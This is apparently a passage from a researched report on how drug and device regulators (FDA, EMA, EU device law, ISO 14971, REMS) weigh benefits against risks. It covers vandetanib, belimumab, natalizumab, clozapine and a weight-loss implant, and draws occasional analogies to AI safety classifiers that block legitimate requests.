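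Avoiding a biopsy is a modest benefit, while a delayed cancer diagnosis can be fatal. A woman who forgoes the blood test can still have a biopsy, but a patient who forgoes the implant has few or no other options. The company argues that only 1.3% of the women cleared by the test have cancer, compared with an expected 2% of women with a milder mammogram result, whom doctors already advise to wait. The FDA replies that cancers in the two groups may not be equally harmful, and that the company has not addressed how to weigh avoided biopsies against missed cancers.

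The blood test is a classifier, and loosening an AI safeguard raises the same problem. The looser of the two hypothetical biology classifiers returned about 42,500 legitimate questions to the stronger model for each additional dangerous one it let through. That ratio is far more favourable than 75 to one, but neither ratio is enough to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

### The EMA's eight steps

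European regulators began by clarifying their terms. For an EMA research project, interviewers spoke to 55 staff at six medicines agencies and found that they disagreed substantially about the meaning of "benefit" and, even more, of "risk". Many did not distinguish between the size of an effect and the uncertainty about whether a patient would experience it. According to the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011), the agency responded in 2009 by restructuring its assessment reports, which now describe favourable and unfavourable effects separately and discuss the uncertainties about each.

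In 2011, the EMA went further and built its report template around a general method for making decisions called PrOACT-URL, as Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025), in *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment of oncology drug applications*, explain. The name is an acronym of its eight steps. Applied to vandetanib, a drug for thyroid cancer that surgeons can't remove, they are roughly as follows:

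1. Problem: define the decision, which here is whether to authorise vandetanib for these patients.
2. Objectives: choose the good and bad effects that matter, such as slower tumour growth and disturbances of the heart's rhythm, and decide how to measure them.
3. Alternatives: list the options, in this case a daily dose of 300 mg and a placebo.
4. Consequences: record how each option performs on each effect.
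5. Trade-offs: judge whether the favourable effects outweigh the unfavourable ones.
6. Uncertainty: consider how weaknesses in the evidence affect that judgment.
7. Risk tolerance: decide how much risk is acceptable for this medicine, given the severity of the disease and the need for new treatments.
8. Linked decisions: check the decision against similar past ones, and consider what precedent it sets.

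The last step, which has no equivalent row in the FDA's framework, is meant to stop a regulator from accepting a risk in one medicine and rejecting the same risk in a similar one without a reason. The EMA also publishes its assessment report whether the medicine is authorised or refused, so outsiders can check for such inconsistencies themselves.

Regulators record the results of the fourth step in an effects table, a short summary of the effects that could tip the balance. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) contains one for vandetanib. The project team compiled it as an illustration, using figures from the agency's public assessment report. Its main numbers, with the differences added, are these:

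| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 19.3 months | 30.5 months | 11.2 months longer |
| Patients whose tumours shrank substantially or disappeared | 13% | 45% | 32 more per 100 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% | 8.8 more per 100 |
| Serious events linked to a disturbed heart rhythm | 1.0% | 13.4% | 12.4 more per 100 |
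| Serious infections | 36.4% | 49.8% | 13.4 more per 100 |

Another column lists the remaining doubts. The main trial was short compared with the time patients would spend on the drug, so more of them might develop dangerous heart rhythms later. The trial also included very few patients confirmed to lack a mutation in the RET gene, which left the drug's effect on such patients unclear.

The table's rows can't be added up as they stand because they are in different units. But the table reduces a long dossier to a question an outsider can understand. Are about 11 more months before the cancer grows worth one additional serious heart event for every eight patients treated, along with more diarrhoea and infections? People who agree on every number in the table could still answer differently.

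Assessors use judgment in choosing which effects to list in an effects table. The project team recommended including only effects that make an appreciable difference to the balance of benefits and risks, and any effect that assessors leave out gets no weight in the rest of the assessment. But the table shows benefits and harms side by side, which makes it harder to discuss one and forget the other. Since 2015, the EMA has asked for an effects table for every new active substance and for important extensions of a medicine's use.

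### Adding up the effects

Some regulators have gone a step further and put the effects on a common scale. In multi-criteria decision analysis, assessors convert each effect into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best realistic result. They give each effect a weight, multiply each score by its weight, and add up the results:

Overall score = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

The option with the highest total has the best balance of benefits and risks, given the weights the assessors chose. An invented example shows how much the result depends on those weights. A new painkiller gives good relief to 70% of patients, compared with 50% for an older one. It also causes 12 serious stomach bleeds per 1,000 patients, compared with 4 for the older drug. Relief scores 0 if no patients get good relief and 100 if all do. Bleeding scores 100 if there are no serious bleeds and 0 if there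 are 20 per 1,000 patients.

| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Score for relief | 70 | 50 |
| Score for bleeding | 40 | 80 |
| Total if relief has 70% of the weight and bleeding 30% | 61 | 59 |
| Total if relief has 60% of the weight and bleeding 40% | 58 | 62 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from pain relief to bleeding reverses the result, even with the same evidence. Per 1,000 patients, the new drug relieves pain in 200 more people and causes eight more bleeds, or one bleed for every 25 people relieved. With weights of 70% for relief and 30% for bleeding, one bleed counts as much as the relief of about 21 patients, so the new drug scores higher. With weights of 60% and 40%, one bleed counts as much as the relief of about 33, so the old drug scores higher. The weights set how many patients' relief is worth one bleed, and no trial can determine what that number should be.

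The weights also depend on the scales. If the bleeding scale ran from zero to 40 per 1,000, bleeding would need twice as much weight relative to relief to express the same opinion. Assessors therefore use swing weighting, in which they compare the full swing from worst to best on one scale with that on another, asking how big each difference is and how much they care about it. Calling bleeding "more important" than pain relief would be too vague, because a few bleeds in a million patients might matter less than good relief for everyone.

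Scores need not change at a constant rate as an effect grows. In a model of an invented arthritis drug, the EMA project team gave a score of 100 to a treatment after which no patients developed cancer, 50 if 0.5% did, 20 if 1% did and 0 if 2% or more did. An increase in cancer cases from 0 to 0.5% of patients therefore lowered the score by 50 points, as much as an increase from 0.5% to 2%.

Angelis and Phillips (2020), in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*, describe a case in which the outcome depended on how much weight each effect was given. In early 2011, European regulators agreed that belimumab, the first new lupus drug in 56 years, had modest benefits, but they disagreed about its safety. At a one-day workshop, five experts scored two doses and a placebo on nine effects. The 1 mg dose came first with 42 points, followed by the placebo with 40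 and the 10 mg dose with 38. A slightly higher weight on allergic-type reactions would have put the placebo first, and a slightly lower weight on potential serious harms, such as tumours, would have favoured the 10 mg dose.

The trials had not recorded any of these potential serious harms, so the group tried reducing their weight from 16 to zero. The 10 mg dose then scored 46 and the 1 mg dose 33. Angelis and Phillips say this helped the regulators agree, and three months later the EMA's committee gave a positive opinion, although it had not seen the model.

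The model showed that the dispute came largely from one row, which supports the claim that a model can locate a disagreement. But reducing that row's weight to zero was a questionable way to resolve the dispute. A weight represents how much a harm matters, whereas the absence of the harm in the trials is evidence about how likely it is. Trials can easily miss a rare harm, and the EMA's public report on belimumab stressed the need for a long-term follow-up study. An AI developer who reasoned this way could give an AI-assisted pandemic zero weight because none has happened yet.

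### Why judgment still comes first

The belimumab workshop followed a format that the EMA project tested between October 2010 and February 2011 with national agencies in France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each agency chose a drug it was reviewing. Four to six people, including clinical assessors and experts in the disease, then spent a day building a model with a neutral facilitator. The exercise ran alongside the official assessments and did not affect them.

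All five groups finished a model within the day. Nineteen participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the workshop, first about their agency's usual process and then about the modelling. The modelling had a higher average score on every question, with a mean gain of 1.12 points on a seven-point scale. The largest gain, 2.95 points, was for how easily participants could test the effect of different perspectives on the result.

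Assessors could also use the models to see which disagreements would change the decision. In the arthritis example, which the project team published because details of the real drugs were confidential, the lower dose scored 55 and the placebo 44 when the harms had about 43% of the total weight. The placebo scored higher only when the harms had at least about 74% of the weight, so assessors with quite different values could have agreed on the drug. The result was much more sensitive to changes in the data. When the team assumed a far worse result for the drug on joint damage and a far better one for the placebo, the placebo scored higher. This was a harsh test, since the team shifted each average by the typical variation between individual patients, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the average.

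These findings show that modelling is feasible and that the people who tried it liked it, but not that it leads to better decisions. The team that ran the workshops also designed the questionnaire, there was no comparison group, and the agencies had picked drugs that seemed suitable for modelling. The team acknowledged that it had not worked out when a model would be worth the effort. It also had not recorded the assessors' reasons for their weights.

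Regulators still treat quantitative modelling as optional. Angelis and Phillips report that the FDA keeps its framework purely qualitative, though its staff have occasionally used quantitative analysis, such as when reviewing a home HIV test. The EMA accepts models from companies but doesn't require them. An international group of regulators, companies and academics reached a similar position in *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The report recommends a structured framework for every assessment, and further quantitative analysis only if the balance is close or very uncertain and suitable data exist. Even with that analysis, the group describes the final decision as "a judgement call".

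One reason is that many cases are clear without a model. If a drug cures a fatal disease and causes mild headaches, no plausible set of weights would make the risks outweigh the benefits. Models also don't transfer easily from one drug to another. Each of the five workshops produced a different set of effects, and no effect appeared in all five.

Angelis and Phillips think regulators are too cautious. They argue that people can keep only about five to nine pieces of information in mind at once, and that a difficult drug may have more effects than that. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, in which the experts did clearly better in only about 5%. This is good evidence that people combine information badly, but weaker evidence for scoring drugs, because no later outcome shows whether a regulator gave bleeding the right weight, as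 one does for a prediction. One of the two also facilitated the belimumab workshop and similar sessions for drug companies, so they are not neutral about the method.

Regulators who use a formula must also state how much benefit they would trade for a given harm, which they might prefer to leave implicit. In the arthritis model, the assessors had to compare increasing the share of patients who achieve a major improvement from 0% to 100% with reducing the share who die from 3% to 0%. They found this difficult, but eventually gave the two changes equal weight. Taken by itself, that judgment means that one death counts as much as a major improvement for about 33 people. An assessor who approves a drug without a model may be accepting a similar trade-off without having to write it down. Angelis and Phillips observe that disclosing such value judgments seems to be a very sensitive issue, and that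 the EMA's public reports do not explain how its regulators combine the evidence into a decision.

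## How do medical rules treat a safety control that makes a product less useful?

Some medical precautions prevent injuries but sometimes interrupt treatment for people who were in no danger, much as an AI safeguard can block legitimate requests. For example, a hospital pump may shut itself down when a sensor detects a possible fault, and a pharmacist may have to withhold a drug from a patient who has missed a blood test. European law on medical devices and American law on drugs both limit such precautions.

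### "As far as possible"

Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers who sell medical devices in the EU to reduce risks "as far as possible" without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A manufacturer must therefore keep adding precautions until the next one would make that ratio worse. Without this limit, the duty, read literally, would require manufacturers to keep reducing risk even if that made a device useless, for example by preventing a pump from pumping.

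Suppose a pump delivers a drug that saves 10,000 lives for every million patients, but a fault causes 100 fatal overdoses. A simple valve would prevent 80 of those deaths without affecting treatment, so the manufacturer has to fit it. An automatic shutdown would prevent one of the remaining 20 deaths, but its false alarms would interrupt treatment so often that the pump would save only 9,000 lives. The rule does not require the shutdown, because it would make the pump much worse for patients overall.

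The limit doesn't prevent every loss of usefulness. If the same shutdown prevented ten of the remaining 20 deaths, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost would improve, even though patients as a group would still be far worse off.

Annex I's second test is that the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection for health and safety. A device with every available precaution can still fail this test if it does too little good to justify the remaining danger. Large benefits don't excuse a device from the first test, so a pump that saves thousands of lives can fail it for lacking a cheap valve.

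The Regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses. These have no health benefit to set against their risks, so Annex I applies a stricter standard. They must present no risk, or no more than is consistent with a high level of protection.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but without the condition that doing so must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

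### Design, protect, warn

Manufacturers can use the international standard ISO 14971 to help show that they have met these requirements. BSI, Britain's national standards body, notes that the EU has formally listed the European version as supporting the Regulation. The standard sets out a process for managing risk and requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels (ISO, 2019).

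Van Vroonhoven, who convened the international group that revised the standard, explains the process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Manufacturers first describe what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Sabotage usually doesn't count as foreseeable misuse, but van Vroonhoven points out that manufacturers can reasonably foresee attacks by hackers. Attempts to jailbreak an AI model would presumably count for the same reason.

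Manufacturers then estimate each risk. They can split the probability of harm into two parts, the chance that a dangerous situation arises (P₁) and the chance that it then injures someone (P₂):

P = P₁ × P₂

If a cable frays in one pump in 1,000, and a frayed cable gives someone a shock one time in 50, the chance of a shock is one in 50,000 per pump. The manufacturer considers this figure together with how bad the shock would be, and compares the result with criteria that it wrote down before the assessment began. If the risk is too high, it tries three kinds of control in a fixed order:

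1. Design the danger out, for example by building equipment so that nobody can touch the live parts.
2. Add protection, such as a cover, a lead screen or an alarm.
3. Give users warnings, instructions or training, such as a label telling staff not to reuse a single-use device.

A safe design works whatever the user does, unlike a warning, which works only if the user reads it and wants to avoid the harm. After applying the controls, the manufacturer estimates the risk again and checks whether the controls have created new dangers, such as an alarm that sounds so often that nurses begin to ignore it.

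If the risk is still unacceptable and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may ask whether the device's benefits outweigh that risk. If they don't, it can change the device or restrict its use, perhaps by excluding vulnerable patients. If that fails, it must abandon the product. Even when each risk is acceptable by itself, the manufacturer has to weigh the combined risks against the benefits, because several small risks can add up to a large one.

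Since the benefit question comes last for each risk, a manufacturer can't cite a device's benefits as a reason to skip a practicable precaution. Without the valve, the hypothetical pump saves 10,000 lives and causes 100 deaths, 80 of them avoidable. Someone who only weighed the lives saved against the deaths might still approve it. Under that approach, more avoidable deaths would be acceptable the more useful a product is, so the makers of the most valuable devices would have the least reason to improve them.

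Applied to a frontier model, this order would stop a developer from citing the model's value to medicine to justify not using a classifier that catches weapons requests without interfering with research. It would also favour removing a dangerous skill from the model over screening requests for that skill. Removing a hazard is harder with a model than with a pump, because a model that knew nothing about pathogens would be of little use to vaccine researchers.

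After a device goes on sale, manufacturers still have to collect information about their own products and similar ones, and reconsider the balance of benefit and risk if a technology with smaller risks becomes available. So a precaution that was good enough at launch may later fall short, even if the device hasn't changed.

### The dispute over cost

The earlier EU directives on devices also required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but did not include the ratio limit. An annex to the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 discussed reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and suggested that cost could help decide when to stop reducing them. A broad majority confirmed that edition in a regular review in October 2010. The European Commission formally objected the following month, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation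 and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Notified bodies are the independent organisations that check whether devices meet EU requirements.

The objection led to a new European edition, which Britain adopted as BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012). Its main text was unchanged, but new annexes listed seven points on which the standard departed from EU law, or might seem to. One was that ALARP allows some economic consideration, whereas the directives required risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations". Manufacturers therefore could not use ALARP to justify stopping risk reduction because of cost.

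Manufacturers also could not disregard negligible risks, or stop reducing a risk once it fell below a threshold they had chosen. They had to use design, protection and warnings together unless an additional measure would not improve safety, and they could not claim that information given to users further reduced the risk. They had to weigh risks against benefits in every case, even when their own criteria classed the risks as acceptable.

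The notified bodies' group replied that under a strict reading, manufacturers would not know when to stop reducing risk, and devices could become too expensive for many patients. It also cited the preamble to the main device directive. Since the directive was first published, the preamble had required anyone interpreting the duty to reduce risk to take account of "technical and economical considerations", as long as patients and users were still well protected.

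This is good evidence that the directive's drafters did not mean to exclude cost entirely. But the passage allows only considerations compatible with a high level of protection, so a manufacturer could not use it to justify skipping an important precaution just because it was expensive. The group itself accepted that companies must not trade safety against business interests. It proposed that they stop reducing risk at the level set by recognised standards or, failing those, by best medical practice and the state of the art. The Commission did not accept the paper, and 12 of the 18 people who wrote it were listed with manufacturers or their trade associations.

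The 2017 Regulation finally gave manufacturers a point at which they could stop reducing risk, but defined it by benefit rather than cost. ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025), from a company that runs research for device makers, calls this a "work-around" and argues that ALARP is the right goal for any product that brings a benefit. The benefit-risk ratio limit addresses precautions that harm patients by making a device less useful, but not a very expensive precaution that prevents a single minor burn, since that slightly improves the ratio. It also doesn't clearly address the worry about affordability, because a higher price leaves the ratio unchanged for each patient who gets the device, even if many others can no longer get it.

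The next edition of ISO 14971, published in 2019, was the first to define "benefit", as Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* reports. The definition covers good effects on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health, so a manufacturer's savings don't count. The new edition also tells companies to adopt a policy on acceptable risk, and a note in it, quoted in StarFish Medical's *ALARP to AFAP, the MDR and ISO 14971:2019+A11:2021*, names three possible approaches:

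- reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)
- reduce risk as low as reasonably achievable, a principle that van Vroonhoven traces to limits on radiation exposure
- reduce risk as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio

A company that sells in Europe has less choice than this list suggests. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* says that ISO 14971 permits an ALARP policy but the Regulation rules out economic considerations. Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019*, whose author belongs to the group revising the standard, adds that manufacturers must reduce even a risk that is below a fixed threshold if a practicable measure would do so without worsening the benefit-risk ratio.

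Specialists disagree on what ALARP means for devices. Much like HSE, the device design company StarFish Medical describes it as allowing economic factors to influence which risks are acceptable. Van Vroonhoven explains "reasonably practicable" as technically feasible in practice, which seems to exclude cost.

StarFish Medical also considers it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that a risk is as low as possible, because another control might always reduce it slightly. Companies can instead look to the "state of the art", meaning what people in the field generally accept as good practice. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), from the British standards body BSI, says this need not be the most advanced solution. It says manufacturers should not use cost to justify accepting unnecessary risk, but acknowledges that cost may influence the evidence of what the state of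 the art is. For example, a precaution so expensive that nobody uses it is unlikely to become accepted as good practice.

### Legal limits on drug restrictions

American drug law explicitly takes the burden of a precaution into account. If the FDA decides that a drug's benefits will outweigh its risks only with extra precautions, it can require the company to run a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* requires the agency to first consider how many people are likely to take the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, and how much the drug is expected to help. The agency must also consider how serious the possible harms are, how often they occur in similar people who don't take the drug, and whether the drug is a new substance.

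The mildest programmes consist of leaflets for patients or letters to doctors, and some require special packaging, such as single-dose packs for drugs that people might abuse. In the strictest, the FDA may restrict access by requiring doctors to complete training, pharmacies to obtain certification, or patients to join a register, have regular check-ups or show a test result before they receive the drug. It may impose these restrictions only on an effective drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would take off the market. If it originally approved the drug without them, it must also find that milder measures are not enough.

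The law therefore compares a restricted drug with no drug at all, as Anthropic did when it argued that a broad block on biology was better than holding back the whole model. But it goes on to limit the restrictions themselves:

- They must be commensurate with a specific serious risk named on the drug's label.
- They must not be unduly burdensome on patients' access to the drug, given that risk. The FDA has to think particularly of people with serious diseases, people with functional limitations, and people who have difficulty getting health care, for instance because they live in rural areas.
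- As far as practicable, they must minimise the burden on the health care system, by matching the restrictions on drugs with similar risks and fitting in with the ways that hospitals and pharmacies already obtain and dispense medicines.

Within 30 days of imposing a restriction, the FDA must publish it and explain how it will reduce the risk. The company must then assess the programme within 18 months, within three years and in the seventh year. The company can propose removing a restriction at any time, and the FDA can require changes if the burden on health care is greater than necessary. The agency must also use an advisory committee to ask patients, doctors and pharmacists how to avoid undue burdens.

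A company with an approved drug also may not use the drug's safety restrictions to block or delay approval of a cheaper copy, since it could profit from keeping competitors out. Anthropic's limits on AI development raise a similar conflict of interest.

The law doesn't define "unduly burdensome" or set a limit on missed treatments, so the FDA has to use judgment. But the law makes lost access a reason to loosen a restriction and requires checks for that loss on a fixed schedule. None of the published AI safety frameworks described earlier gives lost use comparable weight.

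### Natalizumab's return to the market

In November 2004, the FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) for relapsing forms of multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system that can cause lasting disability. The manufacturer withdrew it in February 2005 because three people in its clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection. Two of them died, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, reported the rate as three cases among about 3,000 treated patients, or 0.1%.

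The same article cites findings that the drug was about twice as effective as existing medicines at preventing relapses and appeared to slow the disease. Taking it off the market removed both the risk of PML and this benefit for everyone who might have used it.

Three cases allowed only a rough estimate of the risk. A standard statistical calculation gives a plausible range of about one in 5,000 to one in 340. Before an advisory panel met in March 2006, FDA staff wrote that the risk was "not well quantified" and that it was unclear which patients would have an acceptable balance of benefits and risks. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of Tysabri* reports that all 12 panel members still voted for the drug's return. They disagreed about who should get it, and five opposed its use as a first treatment.

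The FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market in June 2006, under a restricted distribution programme. FDA (2006) said the drug was for patients who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them. They were to take it without other drugs that alter the immune system, because nobody knew enough about how these combinations would affect the risk. A presentation by Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, says the programme was meant to ensure that patients and their doctors understood the benefits and potential risks.

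The FDA did not expect these measures to eliminate PML. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged there would be further deaths, and that an official described the drug's return as one of very few such cases. The restrictions favored patients with few alternatives. They mainly disadvantaged people who might have done better starting with natalizumab but now generally had to try another treatment first.

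*Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences* surveyed 651 people with the disease to estimate how much of this risk patients would accept. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary treatments that differed in effectiveness and risk. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much added risk participants would accept for a given improvement. Delaying disability mattered most to them. They would accept a 0.38% annual risk of death or disability from PML in return for a fall in relapses from four to one and a delay of five years rather than three before the disease progressed.

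The survey figure is almost four times the 0.1% rate of PML in the trials. The comparison is rough because the survey figure is per year, while the trial figure covers however long patients took the drug. The trial figure also counts every case of PML, whereas the survey counted only death or disability. According to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, PML can be fatal in 20% of those affected and cause serious disability in 40% of survivors. On those figures, about 52 of every 100 cases end in death or serious disability, so counting only those cases in the trials would widen the gap.

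The survey therefore supports the decision to bring the drug back, but it doesn't establish that patients who take natalizumab have knowingly accepted the danger. Survey participants have the stated risk in front of them, while patients in a clinic may misremember it or never have understood it. The risk also rises with longer treatment. In a trial described in *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge*, 51.5% of patients underestimated the risk of PML after two years on the drug. A restriction that improves patients' understanding can be useful even if it prevents few infections directly, because their consent is better informed.

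### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs. According to The Medical Letter, it is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic for schizophrenia and has reduced suicide risk more than other antipsychotics. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can reveal the problem early enough for doctors to act.

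The FDA set up a REMS for clozapine in 2015. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and patients had blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks, then every month. Powers Health's *FDA makes access to clozapine easier for patients with schizophrenia* (2025) explains that the results went into a database that pharmacists could check. If a result was missing, the patient might not get the drug. The checks caught people who really were at risk, but they could also stop treatment for someone whose blood was normal and whose paperwork was late, which is what an AI safeguard would call a false positive.

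In February 2025, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, which it formally removed on June 13. The agency still recommends the blood tests at the same intervals, and the label still carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning, but pharmacists no longer have to see a test result before they dispense the drug. The ASCP (2025), a society of specialists in psychiatric drugs, said prescribers can now base their decisions on the welfare of individual patients.

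The evidence that the programme caused missed treatment comes largely from people who experienced or saw it. At a public hearing in November 2024, patients and caregivers said the programme could impede access. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine* (2025) reports that the programme sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions to treatment. These accounts show that the harm was real, but not how common it was. The FDA's (2025) explanation of the decision gives no figure for interrupted treatments, or for the suicides and relapses that may have followed.

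There is also no figure for the harm that the programme prevented. The FDA reviewed 20 years of data from different health systems and concluded that the risk of severe neutropenia is greatest in the first several months and never falls to zero. It also found that more prescribers appear to understand the danger than when the drug was approved in 1989, and that medical training now covers it better. The agency studied how often doctors order the tests, which matters a great deal once testing is voluntary, but its explanation does not report the result.

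The FDA's advisers agreed that blood monitoring should continue, but concluded that drug safety no longer depended on documenting it through the REMS. Compulsory reporting should therefore be judged by how many deaths it prevented beyond those that voluntary testing would have prevented. In a hypothetical group of patients, 20 might die of infections without blood tests, four with voluntary testing, and three with compulsory reporting. Testing would then save up to 17 lives, only one of them because reporting was compulsory. If the reporting requirement also caused interruptions to treatment that led to two suicides, it would do more harm than good, even though the tests themselves are well worth having.

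An AI developer should likewise measure a stricter classifier by the dangerous requests it stops that a looser one would miss. The FDA's explanation suggests that the clozapine programme's additional protection had shrunk as doctors learned more about the drug. That is a plausible reason to end the programme, but without numbers an outsider can't check how close the decision was.

The FDA took about ten years to remove the restriction, even with a schedule of reviews and a legal duty to avoid undue burdens. The agency can require another programme if new safety data show that one is necessary, but it will have to find those data elsewhere because doctors no longer have to report their patients' blood tests to the REMS.

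## How much do patients' own preferences count?

Patients told the FDA that the clozapine programme could interrupt their treatment. Researchers design preference surveys to measure trade-offs that this testimony could not show, such as how much extra risk of infection patients would have accepted to avoid the programme's paperwork. The FDA uses evidence from patients to judge how valuable or burdensome a precaution is, as well as the drug itself.

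### Preferences and outcomes

FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) defines preference information as an assessment, in words or numbers, of how desirable or acceptable patients find the features that differ between treatments. This information should cover the risks patients refuse as well as those they accept.

A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own account of their health, without a clinician's interpretation. A patient who rates their pain at seven out of ten is reporting an outcome. Their willingness to give up some mobility to reduce that pain to four is a preference. Researchers can collect thousands of pain scores in a trial without learning whether the patients thought the relief was worth the side effects.

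Preferences matter most to the FDA when no treatment is clearly best for everyone, when the evidence is very uncertain, or when patients disagree with one another or with their doctors. Researchers can sometimes infer preferences from the treatments patients choose (revealed preferences). But nobody can choose a device that is still under review, and real choices also depend on what patients can afford. Most studies therefore collect stated preferences, by asking people what they would choose.

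### From choices to weights

A discrete-choice experiment measures how much each feature of a treatment matters to patients, using repeated choices like those in the natalizumab survey.

Researchers usually start by interviewing patients to find out which features, or attributes, affect their decisions. They then give each attribute several levels, such as a weight loss of 10, 15 or 20 kg. The levels should at least cover the results researchers expect in clinical trials, according to FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, the American text of a draft international guideline. Eight attributes with three levels each would make 6,561 possible treatments (3⁸), so participants see only a selection. Mühlbacher and Bethge (2013) used such a selection in a German survey of 110 patients, reported in *Preferences of overweight and obese patients for weight loss programmes*.

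The last step is to fit a statistical model to the answers. In a hypothetical survey with only two attributes, two pairs are enough to do this by hand:

| | Device A | Device B | Participants who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 20 kg lost, 3% risk of a serious complication | 10 kg lost, 1% risk | 60% |
| Second pair | 20 kg lost, 5% risk of a serious complication | 10 kg lost, 1% risk | 50% |

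A common model, the logit, assumes that the balance of choices depends on the differences between the two devices:

ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B) = w × extra kilograms lost − r × extra percentage points of risk

Here w is the weight on losing one more kilogram and r is the weight on one more percentage point of risk. The first pair gives 10w − 2r = ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.4. The second gives 10w − 4r = ln(50 ÷ 50), which is 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2r ≈ 0.4, so r ≈ 0.2 and w ≈ 0.08.

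The maximum acceptable risk is the highest chance of a stated harm that a person would accept in return for a stated benefit. It is the point at which the harm exactly cancels the benefit:

Maximum acceptable risk = (w × extra kilograms lost) ÷ r

If patients lose 5 kg more with a new device than with an old one, the most additional risk they would accept is (0.08 × 5) ÷ 0.2, or 2 percentage points. The same preference weights give the smallest benefit that would justify a known risk. Three additional percentage points of risk would require an additional weight loss of (0.2 × 3) ÷ 0.08, or 7.5 kg.

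The maximum is the level of risk at which the group splits evenly between the two devices, not a level that patients are happy with. If the new device added one point of risk, half the maximum, the model predicts that about 55% of participants would choose it and 45% would keep the old one. The calculation assumes that each kilogram counts the same as any other, and likewise each point of risk, which real surveys have to check. The draft guideline advises against applying the weights to levels that the survey did not include.

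Weights like these can replace the ones assessors chose in the EMA's workshops. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, applied patients' weights to trial results for several epilepsy drugs and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the clinical studies.

### The weight-loss survey and the Maestro implant

The FDA's device centre sponsored the first survey meant to give it such numbers for an approval decision. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) published the results in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*. The team surveyed 540 obese people, according to BioCentury's *FDA integrating patient preference into device decisions*.

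The participants came from an online panel representing a cross-section of the US population, and they resembled obese Americans in general. The researchers sampled separately at different levels of body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height, to get precise estimates for both heavier and lighter participants. They also tested the questions in face-to-face interviews and checked whether the answers were consistent.

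The imaginary devices differed in how much weight people lost, how long they kept it off, and how far related illnesses improved. They also differed in the risk of death, side effects, time in hospital, type of surgery and restrictions on diet. A substantial share of participants would accept the risks of a surgical implant if they lost enough weight. The researchers used the importance participants gave each feature to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss a patient would require before accepting a given device. They also grouped participants by their tolerance for risk and estimated what percentage would prefer a device to staying as they were. This could show a regulator how many patients might want a risky device, which an average would not show.

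The FDA soon had a use for the survey. The Maestro system is an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve in the abdomen to make people feel full sooner. In its main trial, 239 people had surgery, and one in three received an inactive sham device. After a year, people with the real implant had lost 24.4% of their excess weight (the weight above a healthy level), compared with 15.9% in the sham group, according to Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The difference of 8.5 percentage points was statistically significant but fell short of the trial's goal of 10. The trial also missed its goal for the share of patients who responded well. It met its safety goal, with serious complications from the device or the surgery in 3.7% of patients, against a limit of 15%.

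The Hospitalist's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity* reports that an advisory panel voted 6–2 in June 2014, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. In January 2015 the FDA approved the implant for people with a BMI of 40 to 45, or from 35 if they also had a related illness, who had failed at least one supervised weight-loss programme in the past five years. Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity* reports that the agency considered the trial, the panel's recommendation, and the survey, in which a group of patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss it offered. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from RTI International, which helped run the survey, describes this as the first time the FDA had considered preference evidence in an approval.

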